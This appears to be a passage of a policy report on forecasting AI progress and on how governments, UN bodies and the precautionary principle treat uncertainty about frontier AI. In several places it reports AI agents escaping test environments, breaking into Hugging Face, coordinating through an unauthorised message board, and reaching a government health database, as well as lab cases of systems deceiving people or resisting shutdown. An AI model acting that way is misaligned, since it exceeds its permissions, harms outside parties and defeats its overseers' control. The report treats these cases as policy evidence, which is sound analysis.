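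Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some past growth came from these easier gains, but extending the trend in a straight line assumes that the next tenfold gain will be as easy as the last.

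A deeper weakness is that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like exponential growth. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and it warns that if it fitted a levelling-off curve instead, small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. The trend therefore contains almost no information about when it will end. Early in 2026 the online analysis *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time shows no sign of that slowdown yet, but it doesn't rule one out for 2027.

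There is also a dispute about whether the trend describes useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks inside the two companies. Extending METR's chart gives horizons at 80% success that are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

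Part of this gap is expected. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. Naam's comparison also uses METR horizons inferred from another index, because METR had not measured every model. But the slower growth is a serious challenge, since the doubling time may not carry over from tidy tasks to messy ones. For a treaty, it matters which kind a dangerous task resembles. A software exploit either works or fails, so hacking is probably closer to METR's tasks than running a research programme is.

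### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends a trend in a different quantity, a score that combines results from multiple benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so no model has to take every test. Old and new models can therefore share a scale even though the old tests are saturated. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a score is informative only in comparison with other scores. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

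Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, but warned about the quality of data from before 2023.

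In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Epoch's newsletter reported as a record and above the earlier trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there would have brought the top score to about 167 by Fable's release 2.16 years later. Fable 5.2 was therefore roughly 7 points, or half a year, ahead of that projection. Scores change by a few points as Epoch adds results and refits the index. For example, Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which had risen to 169 by November. A change of that size could explain some of Fable's lead but probably not all of it.

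A single score above the trend line isn't enough to show that progress has sped up. Scores may jump once and then rise at the old rate, and it takes several more models to distinguish this from faster growth. At the present pace of releases, that could take six months or a year, which is short compared with the time needed to make a treaty but long for anyone deciding whether to pause a training run.

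Gains on a single benchmark can be faster still. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a 16-fold rise in about 13 months. That growth rate cannot continue for long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. The same table lists scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and another Claude model, so about half of the top score came from a single release. A government that checked a month earlier would have formed a quite different view of how much freelance work AI could do.

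### Asking experts

Surveys can produce forecasts on questions for which no trend exists. Researchers ask many people a precisely worded question, collect their dates or probabilities, and usually report the median. These forecasts are human judgements, so their accuracy is limited by how well the respondents understand a technology that keeps surprising its developers.

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear risk, and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

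The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the accuracy of forecasts made in a tournament. In one question, participants predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. The experts gave a probability of 8.6% to this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

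The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about harder mathematics, namely the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Each carries a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

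Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that an Anthropic mathematician had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude.

Success in 2026 is compatible with a forecast of 60% by 2040, but it makes the forecast look poor. If the experts had thought the event equally likely in each year, 60% over 15 years would imply a chance of about 6% in the first. Most of them probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the first-year chance even lower.

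Better-chosen experts might not have narrowed the forecasts much. Only 120 of the 277 were computer scientists or worked in the industry, but Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so about half the variation would remain even if negotiators persuaded all the experts to agree.

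### Scenarios and the three paths to 2030

A scenario describes what would follow from a set of assumptions about causes. It can include events that have never happened, such as AI systems doing most of the research that produces their successors. Past trends contain no such events, and survey answers about them are only as informative as the scenarios respondents have in mind.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow, perhaps because developers run short of data or electricity; continue at about the recent rate; or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. The OECD's stalled and slowing scenarios both describe a slowdown.

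By November 2026 there was some evidence of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Its main result, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the inference. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

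The effect of a doubled pace of research depends on whether the speedup compounds. If faster research yields better AI, which speeds up research again, growth outruns any fixed doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. But researchers still need computing power for experiments, and the remaining problems may get harder, so progress could instead settle at a faster but steady rate. Forecasters who expect a transformation in 2027 disagree with those who don't mainly about which of these outcomes will occur, and a single estimate of today's pace can't settle that question.

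The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how automated research might lead to superintelligence. Its record so far is mixed. It forecast that the best models would score 85% on a standard coding benchmark by the end of August 2025, but the reported score was about 75%. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

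That estimate surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep only its AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group favours an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, for which it has written a plan called *AI 2040*.

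METR, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all point to rapid acceleration, but together they give a negotiator something closer to one confirmation than three. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call the METR report the biggest single influence on their new forecast, Cotra's calculation starts from the same report, and that report rests largely on evidence from one company.

Detail is the other weak point of scenarios. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of happening. Vivid detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely, even though every added step makes it less likely. Negotiators can still use scenarios to test a draft treaty. They might learn that it would work under slow progress but fail under acceleration, without having to agree on how likely acceleration is.

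### Five years of negotiation

Small differences in forecast doubling times become large over the time a treaty can take to negotiate. If negotiations last five years (60 months), the length of task a model can do grows by a factor of about 380 (2^(60/7)) with a seven-month doubling time and about 33,000 (2¹⁵) with a four-month doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
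|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the long-run trend) | 3.3 times | 11 times | 380 times |
| 4.8 months (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | 5.7 times | 32 times | 5,800 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 33,000 times |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

This is arithmetic, not a prediction. Starting from a horizon of one working week, the seven-month rate leads to tasks of more than seven years, and the four-month rate to tasks of more than 600 years. Nobody could time a person on tasks that long. Cotra doubts that the measure would still be meaningful, because a project of many person-years can usually be split into pieces of a few weeks each. A model that could do each piece and manage the handovers might finish projects of almost any length.

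The table shows that errors in the doubling time can matter much more over five years than errors in the measured horizons. If METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date at which a model reaches a given level moves by about 8 months with a seven-month doubling time and 5 months with a four-month one. Mistaking a four-month doubling time for a seven-month one makes the five-year figure wrong by a factor of 86. Even a 10% error in the four-month doubling time changes the five-year growth factor from 33,000 to anything from about 13,000 to 100,000. Over one year, the same error changes the growth factor from 8 to something between 6.6 and 10. Trends can therefore support a decision about next year's models quite well, but they are a poor basis for a numerical ceiling meant to suit the models of 2031.

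### Have the errors run in one direction?

Many of the large errors came from forecasting progress that was too slow. Experts expected Olympiad gold five years too late, and their forecast for FrontierMath was off by about four years. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. After Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned this forecast as much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the January median was too low, but the revised guess may prove too high unless a later model exceeds 100 hours before the year ends.

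Some forecasts have also clearly overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes that month. *AI 2027* predicted higher coding scores for that month than models achieved. Naam would also count as errors the forecasts that treated benchmark gains as gains in real work.

Part of the apparent bias comes from when people check. If experts predict an event for 2040 and somebody checks in 2026, either the event has already happened and the forecast was too slow, or it is too early to judge. Nobody can show that a forecast was too fast until its date arrives. Surprising progress in mathematics also gets attention, while hardly anyone writes about the questions on which progress was ordinary. The record therefore supports a moderate suspicion that experts underestimate progress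 on well-defined technical tasks. It is much weaker evidence about AI's effects on the economy or on security, where Hong and others have found top benchmark scores alongside disappointing work.

The errors also differ in size. Models passed the eight-hour mark about six months after the date Greenblatt had considered, whereas the forecasts that underestimated progress in mathematics were off by years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Olympiad forecasts covered a much longer period and so had more room for error, but treaty planning requires long-range forecasts like these.

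Suppose governments in 2022 had wanted an agreement in force before AI reached Olympiad gold, and that it would have taken five years to negotiate. The median expert forecast for gold was 2030, so they could have planned to start as late as 2025. AI reached gold in 2025, so the agreement would have been two years late even if they had started at once. Planning for the date by which experts gave gold a 10% chance would still have been too late, because they gave only an 8.6% chance to gold by 2025. If the bias is real, negotiators need to move the whole forecast earlier and widen it, and there may be no safe date left to start a treaty that takes five years to negotiate.

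## How governments and scientific panels use uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

In 2023, governments cited their poor understanding of frontier AI as a reason to work together. Officials and scientists have since drawn stronger conclusions from the same premise, going as far as calling for frontier models to be licensed. Some of these conclusions follow almost directly from uncertainty, but others need a further premise that speakers often leave out.

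### From uncertainty to research at Bletchley

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". The paper described what the models of the time could do and what might go wrong, and noted that experts disagreed about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The government concluded only that more research was needed.

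Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The declaration says the risks arise partly because frontier capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". It calls a better understanding of the risks especially urgent, citing the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI". It also calls for international cooperation, but for the separate reason that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature".

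Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason for research but only a weak reason for cooperation. If a poorly understood risk could harm only the country that created it, other countries would have little reason to demand a say. Countries along a river have good reason to cooperate against pollution even if they understand it perfectly. The signatories needed to claim both that AI's risks are uncertain and that they cross borders, but AI became a subject for diplomacy because its risks cross borders.

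The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies that could differ from country to country. The declaration was not binding and set no limit on what anyone could build, which probably helps explain why the United States and China could both sign it.

### A panel that may not recommend

In 2024 a group of United Nations advisers proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports governments treat as the reference on climate science (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

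The members began work in February 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that the members came from 37 countries and wrote the report in about a month and a half, using data through May.

The United Nations transcript of the launch contains the fullest explanation of why the panel makes no recommendations. An Al Jazeera reporter pointed out the American government had just withdrawn and then restored two Anthropic models, and asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Member states were to draw the conclusions at a separate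 forum.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", arguing that the longer countries go without common rules for AI, the less control they and their citizens will have over where it leads. This argument is about losing influence, so it would hold even if everyone knew exactly what AI could do. Guterres also said, "We can no longer say we did not know." Minutes later Yoshua Bengio told the same audience that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws. Both can be right, because Guterres was speaking of the evidence already collected and Bengio of what the systems might do next. But the two statements support different responses. Governments can design a remedy for a harm they know about, but if they know only that a harm can't be ruled out, they have to decide how much to spend on something that may never happen.

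### "No scientific guarantees"

UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports the panel's most quoted finding, that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions and that evidence is accumulating of cases in which they already do.

The lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger, since engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either. A better reason for concern is that engineers can usually estimate how likely a bridge is to collapse under a given load, while nobody can yet make such an estimate for an AI agent in open-ended use. The accumulating cases are stronger evidence, although the examples Ressa gave at the launch were of systems that deceived people or resisted being shut down in laboratory settings.

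Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who must agree tend to drop the most alarming claims. That is plausible, but such a group also drops the most reassuring claims. It will favour statements that give no probability, such as "there is no guarantee". The wide agreement therefore gives governments good evidence that control methods are incomplete, but very little evidence of how much this matters.

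The panel's later brief on agents, published in September as the General Assembly's annual session opened, relied more on events that had already happened. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, the panel described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had left their test environment in July and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The incident refutes the view that a leading developer's safeguards reliably hold, and it reduces the need to cite uncertainty as a reason to cooperate. But one incident can't establish how often agents misbehave or whether they could cause a catastrophe.

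### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel hands its evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports delegations from 163 countries, so 193 is probably the number entitled to a seat. More than 3,000 people took part.

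The Dialogue can discuss rules but not impose them, and it moves slowly. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it would grow by a factor of between 2.7 and 7 in that time. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the first chance to review them, and perhaps give them more power, comes in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, but Oweke thinks a larger role for the UN depends on persuading the American government, and he called that "an extremely uphill task".

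Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues for a narrower UN role. National governments would keep whatever they can handle, and the UN would concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting and sharing information about AI incidents. On this view, a government's ignorance of what a model can do is not by itself a reason to move the decision to the UN.

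### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council debated AI in September 2025. The UN's record of that debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, shows that speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and discussed subjects ranging from sustainable development to weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that a narrower meeting in 2026 was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened that meeting while it held the Council's presidency. It argued that the Council should be involved because AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in hacking, biology and chemistry, which makes it a matter of international security.

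Recent incidents had also made the subject harder to postpone. In the months before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their agents had reached real outside systems, in several cases during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. Bengio also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

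The speech links uncertainty to restraint in a single sentence, where Bengio concedes that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but calls the severity of the risks extraordinary. He bases the case for restraint on that severity and treats uncertainty as something to be overcome. Later he compares humanity's situation to "a car speeding blindly into dense fog", which makes the uncertainty itself the reason to slow down. The image is persuasive because it builds in the assumptions that there may be something dangerous on the road and that the driver loses little by braking. President Trump rejects both assumptions. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, and he argues that slowing down would help China catch up.

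The company heads asked for less, though more than companies usually request. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Bengio's condition was similar, but he named independent experts as the judges, and Xinhua does not report Altman naming any. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities.

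Dario Amodei of Anthropic began by proposing agreements narrow enough for every country to accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is easier to justify under uncertainty than a limit on the models themselves, because governments already agree that these weapons are unacceptable and can forbid attempts to develop them without knowing how much a model would help.

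Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, accepted that the world knew too little about what agents were doing but proposed a different remedy. He suggested that companies might have to share complete records of their agents' actions, and he called for wider use of open-source AI to keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries. Delangue wants more people to have the most capable systems, whereas licensing would restrict who may build them. He also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He had direct experience of the problem, since the July break-in was at Hugging Face.

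### The American and Chinese positions

In the US response to the proposals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development or to constrain it" and ruled out any new structure of global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Kratsios could accept that AI was poorly understood, because he denied only that this justified a pause or global rules.

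The administration has held this position for some time. At the UN in 2025, Kratsios said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a declaration on AI opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS.

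Earlier American governments supported international cooperation on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the international AI principles that the first Trump administration endorsed in 2019. It also lists the Bletchley Declaration, an American-led General Assembly resolution and the Council of Europe treaty from President Biden's term. In 2025, however, the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit, even though evidence that AI systems can act against instructions had grown over the same years. If poor understanding or growing evidence of danger led states to cooperate, American policy should have moved toward cooperation, so a change of government better explains the shift.

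China's position has been steadier. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. During a visit to Washington that week, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported. These statements of principle don't name a capability that China would give up. Supporting UN oversight also commits China to little while the United States refuses it, so it is hard to tell how China would respond to a specific limit.

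Of the other governments, Britain has the most definite plan. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that controlling AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, with the aim of creating a single set of global safety standards.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The only new agreement that month came from outside the UN. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. Two days later Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control AI. By 26 September the American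 and Chinese governments had both announced plans to set up the mechanism.

The two American statements are consistent, because a warning system leaves each side free to build what it likes and requires only that it tell the other when something goes wrong. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and that the next high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI is to take place by November. The Chinese statement was one page long, and ABC News called it light on details.

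Bessent wants each government to be able to use the channel to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not establish who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one.

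Suppose an American company's agent leaves its test environment, copies files from a Chinese university and stops when engineers notice two days later. A reporting threshold based on damage might exclude this case, because the files may be worthless. A threshold based on loss of control would include it, along with many trivial escapes that never leave the company's own network. The American government can report only what it knows, and the company would know first. A channel between governments therefore depends on domestic rules requiring companies to report quickly, which is part of what Bengio asked the Council for.

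It is also unclear from the reports whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that Trump had directed the dialogue and that it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The next day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the two countries had launched the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Yet on 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month. By "launched", Sputnik may have meant only that the two governments had agreed to talk.

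### Four conclusions from one premise

Speakers at Bletchley, Geneva and New York used uncertainty to argue for four policies: sharing science, warning each other, setting common standards and restraining development. Imagining that the uncertainty disappeared is one way to see how much each argument depends on it.

Uncertainty is the reason to share safety research, and without it the case for sharing would mostly disappear. The only other requirement is that one country's findings can be useful to another. People who think AI is safe and people who think it is deadly can both support the research. In May 2026, Singapore brought researchers together for a second time to agree on priorities for safety research, which did not require a treaty. The results appear in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The main difficulty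 is that some findings are dangerous to share. For example, a full account of how testers drew out a model's hacking ability might help someone else do the same.

Even if governments knew everything about AI in general, including exactly how often agents escape, they would still want to be warned when an agent had just entered their power grid. Uncertainty strengthens the case for sharing warnings, because nobody can plan for failures that nobody has thought of. But the case depends on the premise that an incident in one country can harm another, or that the other country might mistake it for an attack. The incidents of 2026 have made the risk of harm across borders hard to dispute.

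Uncertainty about AI capabilities is a reason both for and against common testing standards. Governments that test models differently can't compare results, and a shared method would let them pool what they learn. But evaluation methods are immature, and a standard adopted now could keep a poor test in use for years. States could reduce this risk by first standardising how testers report results. They might require every laboratory to disclose how many attempts it gave the model and how hard it tried to elicit the capability, without having to agree on which test is best.

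Arguing from uncertainty to restraint requires the most additional premises. "We do not know that it is safe" and "we do not know that it is dangerous" describe the same state of knowledge, which does not by itself determine what a government should do. Someone who wants to slow development also has to argue that the harm could be very severe, that delay would do less harm than it might prevent, and usually that the developer bears the burden of proof.

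| What uncertainty is said to justify | Further premise needed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing science | One country's findings are useful to others | Accepted at Bletchley in 2023; now opposes global governance of AI | Accepted at Bletchley in 2023 |
| Warning each other | Incidents can cross borders, or look like attacks | Agreed in September 2026, details undefined | Agreed in September 2026, details undefined |
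| Common standards | Some methods are good enough to share | Rejects a new global structure; plans to discuss model assessment with China | Not opposed to UN oversight; has named no standard it would accept |
| Restraining development | The harm avoided outweighs the cost of delay | Rejected | Supports human control in principle; has accepted no limit |

The American position on standards is less settled than Kratsios's speech suggests. Much of what Altman and Amodei asked the Council to standardise concerns how to assess a model before deployment, and Bessent has put that subject on the agenda with Beijing. Washington may therefore be objecting partly to the UN as the venue for such an agreement. If so, a standard that the United States and China work out between themselves has better prospects than one that begins in Geneva, although other states would have little say in it.

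## The parts of a precautionary argument

To justify limiting AI on the grounds that it is not known to be safe, a government needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. The usual candidate is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. Diplomats have written versions of it into many environmental agreements since the 1980s, and philosophers have argued for much of that time about whether any version is both coherent and useful.

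### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed that all versions share one form:

If an activity may cause harm of kind H, and the evidence for this meets knowledge condition K, then someone must apply remedy R.

H might be any damage to health, or only irreversible damage. K is the amount of evidence needed before the rule applies, from a bare possibility to near proof. R might be a ban, a safety standard or a research programme. A version becomes stronger if H includes milder harms, K is set lower, or R is more drastic. "Publish your safety tests if there is good evidence that your model could help to kill thousands" is a weak version. "Withdraw your model if it could conceivably hurt anyone" is a very strong version, and would remove every model now in use.

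Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, noticed that when a rule applies on slight evidence (K), it is hard to choose a remedy (R) that works, because the people applying the rule will know little about what causes the harm. A government that merely suspects AI agents could escape human control can't easily tell whether a cap on training compute would prevent this, or whether better network security would do more. Turner and Hartzell also complain that such rules often leave out who must act and who pays.

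### Versions in law

Manson's form makes it easier to compare legal texts that sound alike. The table covers two texts from 1992, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development and Article 3(3) of the UN climate convention. It also covers the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), which governs trade in living modified organisms, and Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's food-safety agreement, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. The last row covers a much stronger text, the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982 with only the United States voting against.

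| Text | Harm (H) | Knowledge condition (K) | Remedy (R) | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures | Forbids one excuse for delay |
| Climate convention, Article 3(3) | Serious or irreversible damage from climate change | A threat, short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures against causes and effects | States "should" act |
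| Cartagena Protocol | Harm to biodiversity, with regard to human health | Too little information to know the extent of the harm | Refusing or restricting an import | States may act |
| Food-safety agreement, Article 5.7 | Harm to human, animal or plant health | Too little evidence to assess the risk, but some relevant information | Provisional measures, with a duty to review them | States may act |
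| World Charter for Nature | Adverse effects on nature | Effects not fully understood | Not going ahead | Activities should stop |

Principle 15 is weaker than its reputation suggests. It tells states not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing measures, but it does not tell them to take any. Turner and Hartzell point out that a government can comply while doing nothing, as long as it gives some other reason. President Trump's argument that slowing AI would help China catch up would count as another reason. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the climate convention's wording very similar, but Article 3(3) of the convention goes further by saying that the parties should take precautionary measures.

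Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and former regulator, dismisses weak versions like Rio's as trivial because no sensible person demands complete proof before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that people have demanded something close to it. In many past cases, opponents of regulation argued that a product's harm was unproven even though there was some evidence for it. Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many had led to no regulation, or only to mild, easily reversed measures such as a warning label on saccharin. This is decent evidence that governments have more often acted too late than too early against pollutants and additives. It applies only partly to AI, because forgoing a general-purpose technology could be a far greater loss than adding a warning label.

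The two trade rules allow individual countries to protect themselves. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country may refuse to import a genetically modified crop even if it cannot say how much harm the crop would do. An equivalent rule for AI would let a country refuse entry to a foreign model, which would help against a faulty product but not against a model that causes harm from abroad.

Article 5.7 is an exception to the food-safety agreement's normal requirement for sufficient scientific evidence. Prevost (2005) explains that negotiators wanted it for situations such as a sudden discovery of insects in a harbour, when officials have to act before anyone has inspected samples from the shipment. A state that uses the exception must seek better evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time.

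WTO judges have also ruled on what "insufficient" means. In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, they held that scientific uncertainty is different from insufficient evidence, so a state cannot use Article 5.7 merely because scientists disagree about a well-studied question. In a later dispute over hormone-treated beef, they accepted that once-sufficient evidence can become insufficient if new findings cast doubt on it. A similar rule would suit AI quite well, since a new generation of models can undo conclusions testers reached about the previous one.

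### Choosing the best worst case

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, has made the best-known attempt to say when strong precaution is rational. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities. In Gardiner's example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, a choice few people would object to.

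As a general rule, though, maximin is far too cautious. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million. Maximin requires the ban, because losing $10 million is worse than gaining nothing. Sunstein adds that a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything it has on eliminating the first few, and have nothing left to address terrible but not catastrophic harms that are 90% likely.

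Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases in which decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Most of these conditions come from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner thinks climate change qualifies, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts this because higher energy prices would push some people into poverty.

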